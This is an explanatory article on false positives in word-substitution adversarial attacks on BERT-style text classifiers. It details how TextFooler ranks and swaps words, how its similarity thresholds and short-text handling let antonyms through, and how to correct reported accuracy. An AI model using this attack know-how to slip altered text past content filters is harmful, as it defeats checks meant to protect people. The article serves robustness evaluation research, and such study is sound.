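# False positives in adversarial attacks on text classifiers

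## What counts as a false positive, and how it distorts measured accuracy

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A sentiment classifier labels a film review as positive or negative, and a topic classifier labels a news story as world, sports, business or science. Developers train a classifier on texts that people have labelled, then test it on labelled texts they kept out of training, called the test set. Its accuracy is the share of those test texts that it labels as people did.

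An adversarial attack is a program that searches for texts a classifier gets wrong. It starts with a text that the classifier, called the victim model, labels correctly. It makes a small edit, such as misspelling a word or replacing one with a near-synonym, and submits the new version to the victim model. It repeats this until the predicted label changes or the attempts run out. An edited text that changes the prediction and passes any checks the attack applies is a claimed success. Researchers usually take a high rate of claimed successes as a sign that the victim model is fragile.

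An attack's claimed success is a false positive if readers would no longer give the edited text its original label. Suppose a review calls a film the director's best, and the attack changes "best" to "worst". A sentiment classifier that now predicts "negative" has classified the new sentence correctly, but the attack records an error. The attack uses only the predicted label and its own checks, so it cannot distinguish such a text from one the model actually misclassified, and the published figures include both.

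Most of the research on this problem dates from 2019 to 2024 and concerns classifiers built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or on closely related models. Some researchers have continued to report raw figures since then. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, presented an attack that cut one film-review classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%. They used software to measure how similar the edited texts were to the originals, but did not report having readers check whether the original labels still applied. *AtomEval* (2026) found that raw success rates substantially overstate valid successes in attacks on fact-checking models.

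### Why a text attack needs a rule about what stays the same

Adversarial examples came to language from computer vision, where the true label is rarely in doubt. TextAttack is an open-source library of attacks on natural language processing (NLP) systems. Its guide, *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, gives the example of a photograph of a pig. After noise too faint to see is added, an image classifier labels the photograph "airliner" with high confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person, so the correct label is still "pig".

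Noise added to an image can be too faint to see, but readers can see any changed word in a sentence, and a single word can turn praise into blame. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) therefore argues that although an image that looks the same has generally kept its label, attacks on text need a separate requirement that the label stay the same. Without that requirement the attacker's task is trivial, since replacing "amazing" with "awful" will change the prediction of any competent sentiment classifier.

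*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) proposes a general definition of a successful attack. The edited text must meet a goal, such as making the victim model assign a wrong label, and the original and edited texts together must satisfy every constraint on a list. The researchers sorted the constraints into four families and illustrated violations with edits to "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" A constraint on meaning rules out "a winter's day", and one on grammar rules out "Shall I compares thee". A limit on edit distance prevents the attack from garbling too many characters. A constraint of non-suspicion rules out "Am I gonna compare thee", which a reader might suspect of tampering. Which constraints apply depends on the attacker's purpose. A plagiarised essay has to be grammatical, while people who download a pirated document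 may not mind visible alterations if the content is intact.

Many attacks require edits to preserve meaning so that the label stays correct, but they can't check this directly, so a common substitute is a similarity filter. A sentence encoder turns the original and edited sentences into vectors (lists of numbers). The filter then computes their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the vectors and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. It accepts the edit if the score is above a threshold. TextFooler, a widely used word-swapping attack, uses this kind of filter. The threshold is a guess about how readers would judge the edit, and when the guess is wrong, the filter can accept false positives.

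### What an edit can do to the true label

An edit can keep the true label, flip it, or leave a text that readers could not clearly label. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) contains 1.5 million claimed successes against BERT and two similar models, and the attacks on one sentence show both a kept and a flipped label. The victim model classified the original sentence, "the acting is amateurish", as negative. Two attacks misspelt the last word, as "amateirish" and "aateurish", and both changed the prediction to positive, although the sentence is still plainly a complaint. Another attack replaced the word with "enthusiastic", which also changed the prediction to positive, but this time positive was correct. All three edits count as successful attacks in the collection.

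An edited text falls into one of four cases, depending on its true label and the victim model's answer. *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sets out these cases in a similar table. Its example is a positive review that ranks a film among an actor's "best" screen work, with "best" replaced by either "top" or "worst".

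| Substitute for "best" | True label of the edited text | Victim model's answer | Attack records | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "top" | positive (kept) | positive | failure | The model is right |
| "top" | positive (kept) | negative | success | The model is wrong: a valid adversarial example, in that the label survived |
| "worst" | negative (flipped) | positive | failure | The model is wrong: the opposite error |
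| "worst" | negative (flipped) | negative | success | The model is right: a false positive |

The attack's results are recorded correctly if the altered text keeps its original label. If the alteration flips the true label, the results are reversed, because a correct answer from the classifier counts as a successful attack and a wrong answer counts as a failed one.

The table has no row for a text without a clear label, because there is no right answer to compare with the model's. Singh and colleagues give an example from BAE, an older attack that uses a language model to propose substitute words. The original line, from a film review, describes passion, melodrama, sorrow, laughter and tears cascading over the screen. BAE replaced "melodrama" with "shame", "sorrow" with "humor", "tears" with "greed" and "screen" with "pages". It is hard to say whether the result praises anything.

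Topic labels can also become ambiguous. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) describes a story about a baseball game into which a language model, told to change the topic, had inserted "stock market" and "National Exchange". The story was no longer cleanly about sports, but it had not become a business story either, because it still centred on the pitcher Randy Johnson. Ordinary attacks produce such cases as well. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) labelled samples of attacked texts by hand, found many that were incomprehensible or fell between two labels, and reported these as a separate category.

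An attacked text is a false positive whether its label has flipped or become unclear, since readers would not give it the original label in either case. Asthana and colleagues counted similarly. They had five crowd workers rate each of 5,581 attacked texts for sentiment or toxicity on a scale from 1 to 5. A positive or negative review kept its label only if the median rating fell on the original side of 3, so reviews that readers found neutral counted as having lost their label, as did those they found reversed. Overall, 67.6% of the texts kept their label. The share was about 81% for abusive comments but only about half for the sentiment datasets, which suggests that no single correction factor will work for published success rates across tasks.

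### The opposite error

In the third row of the table, the true label changes but the victim model's prediction does not. A typical attack discards this case, although the model has made a real mistake. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) defines both kinds of mistake. A "fickle" example changes the model's prediction but not the true label, and an "obstinate" example changes the true label but not the prediction. In one of the paper's obstinate examples, a model judges whether two questions are duplicates. Both questions were originally about the difference between analog and digital systems. After "difference" was changed to "sameness" in one of them, the model still answered "duplicate" with 97.6% confidence.

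Training a model to avoid one kind of mistake can make it more prone to the other. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed this for image classifiers, and Chen and colleagues found it in text. They trained BERT to withstand synonym swaps in a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%, but that of antonym attacks rose from 56% to 63%. Antonym attacks aim at obstinate mistakes, where the model keeps its prediction even though the correct answer has changed. A robustness score that counts only changed predictions would therefore show only the improvement. Training on both kinds of example together lowered the antonym figure to about 34%, but the synonym figure was then about 26%, higher than with synonym training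 alone.

Contrast sets are the standard test for the opposite error. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked specialists to make small changes to texts from existing test sets that would typically change the correct label. The specialists did not consult a model, so that the edits would not reflect one model's quirks. In a negative film review, for example, they changed "copious" gags to "hilarious" ones and a failure to connect with the audience to a deep connection. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples almost the methodological opposite of contrast sets. When an edit changes the correct label and the model changes its prediction to match, a contrast set counts the prediction as correct, but an attack that fails to filter out the edit counts it as an error.

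On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test set to 84.2% on the edited versions. It classified both the original and its edited version correctly in 77.8% of pairs. People scored 94.3% on a sample of originals and 93.9% on the edited texts, so the edits had not made the reviews much harder for people to judge. Tests like this can reveal a model's faults but can't prove it has none, because specialists can write only a few of the possible edits.

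*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) argues that a model's consistency on these tests, meaning the share of sets it gets entirely right, should be compared with what its accuracy would predict. On one of Gardner and colleagues' harder tasks, a model got only 8.0% of the sets entirely right, but an equally accurate model would be less consistent in 95.2% of cases. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) reports on using language models to write the sets. Classifiers often did better on the sets from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini than on the original test, which suggests that the edits may have been too easy.

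### Keeping the label and keeping the meaning

Label preservation means that readers give the edited text the same class as the original. Meaning preservation means that readers agree the two texts mean the same thing. Meaning preservation is usually the stricter test, but an edit can pass either test and fail the other.

Morris and colleagues describe a case in which an edit preserves a text's meaning but changes its correct label. If the task is to distinguish Early Modern English from Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a question but can move the passage into the other class. More often, an edit changes the meaning but not the correct label. Singh and colleagues show an attacked news report in which the Senate passes a bill on space tourism on Thursday instead of Wednesday, which makes the date false but doesn't change the topic.

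Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, treat preserving meaning and preserving the label as separate questions for that reason. Whether an edit preserves meaning depends only on the two texts, while whether it preserves the label also depends on the task. Calling an edit "valid" is therefore unclear without stating what it had to preserve. If a topic classifier moves the space-tourism story to sports because of the new weekday, it has made a real error. Judges of meaning would still reject the example, but judges of the label would accept it. Measuring how often a classifier gives wrong answers requires the judgement about the label. Testing whether an attacker can get a particular message past a filter requires the judgement about meaning, since an edit that destroys the message defeats the attacker's purpose.

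### From claimed successes to a corrected accuracy

The attack success rate, *s*, is the number of claimed successes divided by the number of texts attacked, which are those the victim model first classified correctly. After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the model still classifies correctly if every claimed success counts as an error. TextAttack gives a real count from an attack that works by misspelling. The victim model classified 157 of 200 film reviews correctly, an accuracy of 78.5%. The attack changed the answer on 128 of those 157, a success rate of 81.5%, and the 29 survivors out of 200 make an after-attack accuracy of 14.5%. With *a* for the accuracy before the attack, which researchers call clean accuracy, the relation is

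after-attack accuracy = *a*(1 − *s*).

Now let *v* be the share of claimed successes that judges accept as valid. Claimed successes make up *a* × *s* of the test set, but only *a* × *s* × *v* of it consists of real errors. Subtracting that from the clean accuracy gives

corrected accuracy = *a*(1 − *sv*).

The product *sv* is the real attack success rate. Zhou and colleagues use a revised rate of the same form, dividing the number of claimed successes that reach a minimum validity score by the number of texts the model originally classified correctly.

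Suppose a test set has 1,000 texts. The victim model classifies 900 correctly, and an attack changes its answer on 800 of those. The measured attack success rate is 89%, and the after-attack accuracy is 10%. Judges then read a random sample of 100 claimed successes and reject 40, so *v* is 0.6. At that rate, the 800 claimed successes include about 480 real errors and 320 false positives. Adding the 320 false positives to the 100 texts that withstood the attack gives a corrected accuracy of 42%. The corrected attack success rate is 480 out of 900, or 53%.

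A sample of 100 texts gives only a rough estimate. With 40 rejections, the 95% interval for the true rejection rate runs from about 31% to 50%. Each percentage point of that rate moves the corrected accuracy by 0.8 points, so the 95% interval for the accuracy runs from about 35% to 50%. If judges read 400 texts and rejected the same proportion, the accuracy interval would shrink to roughly 38% to 46%. Even the wider interval lies far above the uncorrected 10%.

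The gap between the two accuracies is *a* × *s* × (1 − *v*), so for a given share of false positives, it grows with the number of claimed successes. In Singh and colleagues' film-review result, claimed successes lowered accuracy by 71 points, to 5.8%. Each tenth of those successes that readers rejected would add about 7 points back. When the same attack ran against a BERT classifier of news topics, accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 73.2%, so rejecting a tenth of the claimed successes would add back about 2 points.

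Human judges also make mistakes, and they disagree with some labels even before an attack. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports that participants gave the dataset's label to 88.78% of unaltered texts and 71.86% of attacked ones. The attacks therefore did not cause all of the disagreement on attacked texts.

Correcting for false positives can raise after-attack accuracy by several percentage points. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) reports a clean accuracy of 81.7% and an after-attack accuracy of 54.0% for a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. Graduate students gave the original answer on 74% of the successfully attacked texts. With *v* = 0.74, the corrected accuracy is about 61%. But the students' accuracy on untouched texts was only 85%. Dividing 74 by 85, as a rough allowance for that baseline, raises *v* to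 0.87 and lowers the corrected accuracy to about 58%. The students' average confidence also fell, from 90% on untouched texts to 75% on attacked ones, which a count of labels alone would not show.

If *v* comes from judges who assess whether the meaning was preserved, the formula also leaves out real errors by the model, such as the one over the changed weekday, where the correct label stayed the same. It then overestimates classification accuracy.

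Even when judges assess the label, the formula counts the model's prediction as correct on every text they reject. This is right if the true label has flipped in a two-class task, because a model that no longer predicts the old label must predict the new one. It is a little less reliable with four news topics, since a sports story may have become a business story while the model predicted "science". It is doubtful for nonsense text, which has no correct label.

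Suppose that of the 40 rejected texts in the worked example, 25 had flipped and 15 had no clear label. Crediting the model for the flipped texts but not the unclear ones gives an accuracy of 30%. Removing the unclear texts, an estimated 120 across the test set, gives 34%. Crediting the model for all the rejected texts gives 42%, but this also assumes that the attack would not have found a valid edit of the same text if it had been told of the rejection.

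## TextFooler and the sentence that became its opposite

TextFooler's developers released some of its outputs, including an edited film review. The original reads "to portray modern women the way director davis has done is just unthinkable", and BERT classified it as negative. TextFooler replaced "unthinkable" with "imaginable", and BERT classified the new sentence as positive, which counted as a successful attack. A GitHub user objected that the two words are antonyms, that a reader would also label the new sentence positive, and that the reported results should exclude such cases.

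The new sentence is odd English, and readers could disagree about its sentiment. Some would agree with the GitHub user that it is positive, since the condemnation is gone. Others would see no clear verdict in calling a portrayal imaginable. A reader who took "just imaginable" to mean "barely imaginable" might still see it as a complaint, but that reading takes some effort. Unless most readers take it that way, the example is a false positive. It passed several checks the attack uses to preserve a text's meaning.

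### How the attack chooses an edit

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler for an attacker who cannot see inside the victim model. The attacker can only submit texts and read back the predicted label and the model's confidence in it.

The attack first measures how much each word matters to the victim model. It deletes the word, submits the rest of the text and records how far the model's confidence in the original label drops. If the deletion changes the predicted label, the attack adds the rise in confidence in the new label. Suppose a model is 95% confident that the review above is negative. Deleting "modern" lowers this to 93%, so "modern" scores 0.02. Deleting "unthinkable" lowers it to 40%, while confidence in "positive" rises from 5% to 60%, so "unthinkable" scores 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. TextFooler works through the words from the highest score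 down, so here it would start with "unthinkable".

TextFooler skips stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar. The list in TextAttack's version of the attack includes "not", "no" and "never", so the attack can't replace these plain negations. But it can still replace words with a built-in negation, such as "unthinkable" and "hardly".

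The attack depends on the ranking. When Jin and colleagues had it edit the same share of each text but choose the words at random, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% with the ranking. The words that most influence a good sentiment classifier are often the ones that tell a reader what the reviewer thought, so the ranking directs the attack to the places where a bad substitute is most likely to change the true label.

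For each word in turn, TextFooler finds the 50 words with the closest vectors and drops any whose cosine similarity to the original word falls below a word-level threshold. It then drops any that are a different part of speech. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses Google's Universal Sentence Encoder to compare the sentence with and without the change. Candidates that score above a second, sentence-level threshold go on to the victim model.

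If any of these versions changes the prediction, TextFooler stops and returns the one the encoder scores as most similar to the original text. If none does, it keeps the substitute that most reduces the model's confidence in the original label and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list without changing the prediction.

### Counter-fitted vectors and the antonyms they miss

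Ordinary word vectors are a poor source of synonyms because programs learn them from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in much the same contexts. A restaurant, for example, can be expensive or inexpensive. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in one widely used set of vectors.

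Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts an existing set of vectors with the help of lists of known synonyms and antonyms. Let *d*(*u*, *w*) be 1 minus the cosine similarity of the vectors for words *u* and *w*. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The method moves the vectors so as to reduce the sum of three costs:

- Each listed antonym pair costs max(0, 1 − *d*(*u*, *w*)), which pushes the two vectors apart until they are at right angles.
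- Each listed synonym pair costs *d*(*u*, *w*), which pulls the two vectors together.
- Each pair of words that were close neighbours at the start costs max(0, new *d* − old *d*), which discourages the method from separating them and so preserves what the original vectors had captured.

After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". Mrkšić and colleagues also tested the vectors on SimLex-999, which contains 999 word pairs that people rated for similarity. For the vectors that TextFooler later adopted, counter-fitting raised the rank correlation with these ratings from 0.69 to 0.74. Individual raters averaged 0.78, so the vectors were nearly as close to the consensus as a typical person. These results explain why Jin and colleagues chose them.

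If counter-fitting fully separates an antonym pair, the pair's cosine similarity drops to 0 and TextFooler's word-level threshold excludes it. But the method directly separates only the pairs on its list. Mrkšić and colleagues had 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, so at most about a third of the words could appear in a pair. A list might pair "unthinkable" with "thinkable" but not with "imaginable". No term in the method's objective pushes an unlisted pair apart, and if the two words started out as close neighbours, the third term keeps them close.

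Unlisted pairs sometimes move in the right direction because the words around them move. Of eight badly misjudged pairs that counter-fitting corrected, five were not on the lists. But the adjusted vectors still rated "groom" and "bride" as too similar, and "dinner" and "breakfast" too. The part-of-speech check doesn't catch such pairs, since a word and its opposite are usually the same part of speech.

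Other substitutions also changed a sentence's meaning, as in the "unthinkable" case. Morris and colleagues printed ten randomly chosen attempts to attack BERT with TextFooler's settings, nine of which changed the prediction. One changed the description of a film from "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and BERT's prediction went from negative to positive. Another changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", and the prediction went from positive to negative. A third replaced "impossible" with "conceivable", almost the same mistake as in the GitHub complaint.

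### What the thresholds were

Jin and colleagues give the word-level threshold as 0.7, which they describe as a balance between variety and similarity, but Morris and colleagues give 0.5 for the same attack. TextAttack's developers, who rebuilt TextFooler for their library, note in their recipe that their analysis of the released code and some tests showed the threshold was really 0.5. The attack therefore accepted words whose vectors were up to 60 degrees apart, whereas a threshold of 0.7 would have limited the angle to about 46 degrees. The difference matters most for a word with few true synonyms, because more distant neighbours then fill the remaining places among the 50 candidates.

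The sentence-level threshold is stricter than it appears. The released code measures similarity as 1 minus the angle between the two sentence vectors and requires a score of at least 0.5. According to TextAttack's developers, the code should have divided the angle by π to put the score on a scale from 0 to 1. With the division, a threshold of 0.5 would have allowed any angle up to 90 degrees. Without it, the limit is 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.88.

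Another discrepancy makes the similarity filter looser. In the paper's prose, the encoder compares each candidate with the source text, but in the pseudocode and in TextAttack's recipe, it compares each candidate with the text as edited so far. The text can therefore drift, because each edit can move the sentence vector by up to about 29 degrees. Two edits could in principle move it 57 degrees from the original, for a cosine similarity of 0.54, and three could move it 86 degrees, for a similarity of 0.07. Few texts will drift this far, since successive edits rarely push in the same direction, but the filter does not prevent it. The attack compares candidates with the original text only when choosing among versions that have already changed the prediction.

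Short texts may bypass the sentence filter altogether. TextAttack's TextFooler recipe compares a 15-word window around each edit and selects an option in the *Sentence Encoder Class* that automatically gives any text shorter than the window a score of 1. The "unthinkable" review has 13 words and the "hardly memorable" one has eight, so the encoder would not have checked either. If the original program handled short texts in the same way, only the word vectors and the part-of-speech check could have prevented the swap between "unthinkable" and "imaginable".

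OpenAttack, a second open-source library, has its own version of the attack, and its *Attackers API* lists a default sentence threshold of 0.5 and a default window of 15 words. However, a threshold of 0.5 is ambiguous unless the scale is given. It allows an angle of up to 29 degrees on the scale of the released code, 60 degrees if it is a cosine, and 90 degrees if the program divides the angle by π. Two studies could therefore both report running TextFooler at 0.5 but use quite different filters.

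### The 2019 results and the human check

Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on 1,000 test texts from each dataset. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% on MR, a collection of one-sentence film reviews averaging 20 words, and from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB, whose film reviews average 215 words. These figures correspond to attack success rates of 87% and 85%. The attack replaced about 17% of the words in the MR reviews, or roughly three words in an average review, and about 6% in the IMDB reviews.

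The researchers also had people check 100 MR sentences edited to attack an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word, and 100 SNLI examples edited to attack BERT. In SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Two university-educated native English speakers completed each task independently, after passing a trial batch.

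The judges rated the grammar of a shuffled mix of original and edited texts on a scale from 1 to 5. The MR originals averaged 4.22 and the edited versions 4.01. The judges also labelled the shuffled texts, and their labels for the edited version matched those for the original in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. They then compared each edited text with its original and rated it similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). These ratings averaged 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. An average of 0.91 could mean that, of every 100 texts, 91 were similar and nine dissimilar, or that 82 were similar and 18 ambiguous.

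For the LSTM, the check supports the paper's main claim. The attack cut that model's accuracy on MR from 80.7% to 3.1%. If 92% of the claimed successes kept their label, the corrected accuracy is still only about 9%. With a sample of 100, the 95% interval for the agreement rate is roughly 85% to 96%, but even at 85% the corrected accuracy would be only about 15%.

The check is much weaker evidence about BERT's results on film reviews. Each attack stops when the victim model's prediction changes, so the texts that fooled the LSTM are different from those that fooled BERT. Attacking BERT also took more word replacements and about a third more queries per review, which gave the meaning more chances to change. Applying the 92% to BERT would raise its after-attack accuracy on MR from 11.5% to about 17%. That correction is small, but it relies on texts made for another model, and the readers whom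 Morris and colleagues later asked about TextFooler's edits did not, on average, agree that they preserved the meaning. The original check involved BERT only on a different task, where 15% of the labels did not match.

Jin and colleagues acknowledged three kinds of error in their edited texts. Some substitutes fit a different sense of the original word, as when "testify" replaced "shows" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money to another. Some broke the grammar, as when "is biking" became "is motorcycle". TextAttack's recipe lets nouns and verbs replace each other, which would allow this kind of swap. Other substitutes changed the correct answer. For example, a description of a kid in a red hat can entail "a kid is running" without entailing "a girl is running", because it leaves the child's sex open.

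They associated this third kind with tasks like SNLI, and wrote that in sentiment classification, changing words might not affect the overall sentiment. That is true of many words in a review, but TextFooler starts with the words that influence the prediction most. Their list of errors does not mention antonyms.

They also attacked BERT without the sentence filter. Removing it lowered accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR and from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB. Out of 1,000 MR reviews, the filter had therefore prevented a claimed success on only about 53, while about 745 others still produced a claimed success with the filter in place. On SNLI, where the sentences average eight words, accuracy fell from 4.0% to 3.6%.

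The effect might be small because the word vectors supplied such good candidates that the filter had little to remove, or because the filter let most bad candidates through. Jin and colleagues' examples suggest that it did remove irrelevant words. The attack replaced "expressive", said of faces, with "affective" when it used the filter and with "diction" when it didn't. But a word's opposite is usually relevant to the sentence it appears in, and sentence encoders tend to score a sentence and its reversal as highly similar.

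False positives can also affect later training. Jin and colleagues added successful attacks on BERT to its training data, each with the label of the original text, and retrained the model. Its after-attack accuracy on MR rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Any false positive in such a set is a mislabelled example, so a model trained on the "imaginable" review would learn to classify it as negative. Some of the measured gain could then come from the model becoming less likely to change its answer when the meaning changes.

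### Why a search for changed predictions collects the filter's mistakes

Even when nearly all the candidates a filter accepts are valid, most of the resulting successful attacks can be false positives. Suppose that 50 candidates for one word pass every check, of which 48 are synonyms that keep the label and two are antonyms that reverse it. The victim model correctly changes its answer on 95% of antonyms and wrongly changes it on 2% of synonyms.

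On average, the two antonyms produce 1.9 changed predictions and the 48 synonyms produce 0.96. Antonyms are 4% of the candidates but account for about two thirds of the changed predictions. The attack discards candidates that don't change the prediction, and almost all of those are synonyms that the filter was right to accept. The filter is 96% accurate across the 50 candidates, but an inspector who read only the ones that changed the prediction would find it wrong most of the time.

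More generally, let *q* be the share of accepted candidates that reverse the label, *h* the chance that the model changes its answer on one of these, and *e* the chance that it changes its answer on a candidate that keeps the label. Then

share of changed predictions that are false positives = *qh* / (*qh* + (1 − *q*)*e*).

Improving the classifier raises *h* and lowers *e*, both of which increase the share. The table uses the same 50 candidates throughout, two of them antonyms, and varies only the invented classifier.

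| Classifier | Changes its answer on antonyms | Changes its answer on synonyms | Average number of changed predictions | Share that are false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 10% | 6.4 | 25% |
| Good | 95% | 2% | 2.9 | 66% |
| Very good | 99% | 0.5% | 2.2 | 89% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 2.0 | 100% |

When a classifier is better, the attack changes fewer of its predictions, but a larger share of the changed predictions are correct for the altered texts. Even a perfect classifier would appear vulnerable, and its measured attack success rate would depend entirely on how often the filter accepted texts whose meaning had been reversed. Improving its robustness score would require a better filter or a model that couldn't distinguish antonyms.

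The filter would have to be very accurate to offset this selection. With the good classifier in the table, false positives would stay below 10% of changed predictions only if *q* were at most about 0.2%, or roughly one antonym per 430 accepted candidates.

These figures describe candidates, but TextFooler returns only one edited version of each text. When several candidates change the prediction, it picks the one with the highest similarity score, so the share of false positives among its final outputs also depends on how the encoder ranks antonyms against synonyms. If the encoder reliably scored antonyms lower, this step would remove many of them, except when an antonym was the only candidate that changed the prediction. That would often happen with a very good classifier.

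The same selection happens when an attack needs several edits. If no candidate changes the prediction, TextFooler keeps the one that most reduces the model's confidence in the original label. A word that weakens the original judgement, such as "adequate" in place of "superb", will usually reduce a good model's confidence more than an exact synonym. Each step therefore favours words that move the text away from its label, and the next comparison starts from the altered text.

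The argument depends on how the classifier handles edited texts, which ordinary test accuracy only partly measures. If a model scores well on untouched reviews but is easily misled by synonyms, most of its changed predictions will be real errors. The LSTM may have been closer to that case, since TextFooler changed 96% of its initially correct predictions on MR, compared with 87% of BERT's. If BERT's predictions changed less often because it was better at recognising synonyms, a larger share of those changes would be false positives, and the 92% label agreement measured on the LSTM's texts would be too high for BERT. BERT's corrected accuracy on MR would be about 26% at 80% agreement and about 49% at 50% agreement.

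## Swapping in antonyms to test the sentence filter

Word-swapping attacks rely on a sentence encoder to reject substitutes that change the meaning. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested whether an encoder can do this. They swapped antonyms into texts and recorded the similarity score.

They began with a public collection of attacks on a BERT classifier of news topics. TextFooler had changed the classifier's answer on 5,885 stories, and on average it replaced about nine of a story's 39 words. Chiang and Lee went back to the original stories and made their own swaps at the positions TextFooler had changed. They put these positions in random order, replaced the word at the first one, then the words at the first two, and so on up to ten. Within a run, every substitute was of the same kind:

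- a synonym that fits the word's sense in the sentence, such as "commend" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it"
- a synonym of some other sense of the word, such as "urge" in the same sentence
- an antonym
- another form of the same word, such as "recommends"
- a random common word
- a random rare word

The researchers took the synonyms and antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by sense. After each replacement, they used the Universal Sentence Encoder, as TextFooler does, to compare the 15 words around it with the same part of the original text. A useful filter would give high scores to synonyms of the right sense and clearly lower scores to antonyms and random words.

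Antonyms scored nearly the same as synonyms as replacements accumulated, and synonyms scored equally whether or not they matched the original word's sense. Other forms of the same word scored highest. Random common words scored lower, but their average stayed above roughly 0.80. To check whether the averages hid a usable gap, Chiang and Lee also plotted the spread of scores after one replacement and after eight. The spreads overlapped so heavily that no threshold could have separated the valid swaps from the others.

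The window may explain part of this. If ten changes are spread evenly over a 38-word story, a 15-word window around the last of them contains only about four. But the scores were even higher when the researchers encoded the whole story.

Chiang and Lee compare these curves with thresholds of "around 0.85 or even lower", but the settings they list vary more than that. BERT-Attack and CLARE, which take substitutes from a language model, require at most 0.7, which even a run of random words would usually pass. TextFooler requires 0.878 and BAE 0.936. A stricter version of TextFooler, from the *Reevaluating* study by Morris and colleagues, requires 0.98 and also raises the word-level threshold. It lets through different bad edits. For example, one successful attack changed "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted". Against BERT on news topics, 43% of the stricter version's replacements were other forms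 of the same word, compared with 5% for ordinary TextFooler.

The result was similar with some stronger encoders. Neither a model trained on a billion pairs of texts nor the best model in a widely used encoder library could reliably separate valid swaps from invalid ones. Two smaller models tuned on human similarity ratings were better on average at telling antonyms from synonyms.

The antonym test concerns whether a substitution preserves meaning. Replacing a word with its antonym in a news story usually leaves the topic label unchanged, but in a film review it can reverse the label as well as the meaning.

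### How few of the candidates are synonyms

A weak filter would do less harm if most of the candidates were good, so Chiang and Lee examined the lists that attacks choose from. For each word that TextFooler had replaced in the news stories, they collected 30 candidates by each of three methods. The first takes the word's nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted word vectors that TextFooler uses. The other two take BERT's most probable words for that position, one with the original word hidden and the other with it visible.

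| Average number among 30 candidates | Counter-fitted vectors | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms of the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonyms of another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Other forms of the word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Antonyms | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Anything else | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

Even the best method offered a synonym of the right sense for only about one word in five. The last row needs some caution because it contains every word that WordNet does not connect to the original, and some of those are good substitutes. In a later paper with two co-authors, Chiang and Lee note that WordNet does not list "great" as a synonym of "good". They did not have readers judge the words in this row, but their examples suggest that most are poor substitutes. For "team" in a headline about a private space launch, the counter-fitted vectors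 offered "squad" and "group", but also "appliance", "chore" and "computers".

Taking candidates straight from WordNet does not solve the problem, because a word's synonyms depend on its sense. The PWWS attack takes its candidates this way and ignores the sense. Of 26,600 words it replaced in successful attacks on news stories, 75% got a synonym for the wrong sense and only 20% got one for the right sense. In one story, "around the world" became "around the cosmos".

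The count of zero antonyms under counter-fitted vectors also depends on a dictionary. Counter-fitting pushes listed antonyms apart, so a count that uses a similar list will find few. For the same reason, a threshold on these word vectors scored 0.98 at separating WordNet's antonyms from right-sense synonyms, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.63 on wrong-sense synonyms. Chiang and Lee list no such word-level check for BAE or CLARE, so the sentence filter has to catch any antonyms that these attacks' language models propose.

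BERT proposes antonyms because it was trained to predict hidden words in ordinary text from the words around them. Reviewers write both "the acting is superb" and "the acting is dreadful", so BERT gives some probability to each word. When an attack hides "superb" and uses BERT to find replacements, nothing left in the sentence shows which of the two the reviewer wrote.

When BERT can see the word it is replacing, it suggests more related words, including antonyms. The table shows that right-sense synonyms, other forms of the word and antonyms all become more common. For the space headline, BERT's suggestions included "google", "my" and "ukrainian" when "private" was hidden, and "personal", "own" and the antonym "public" when it was visible.

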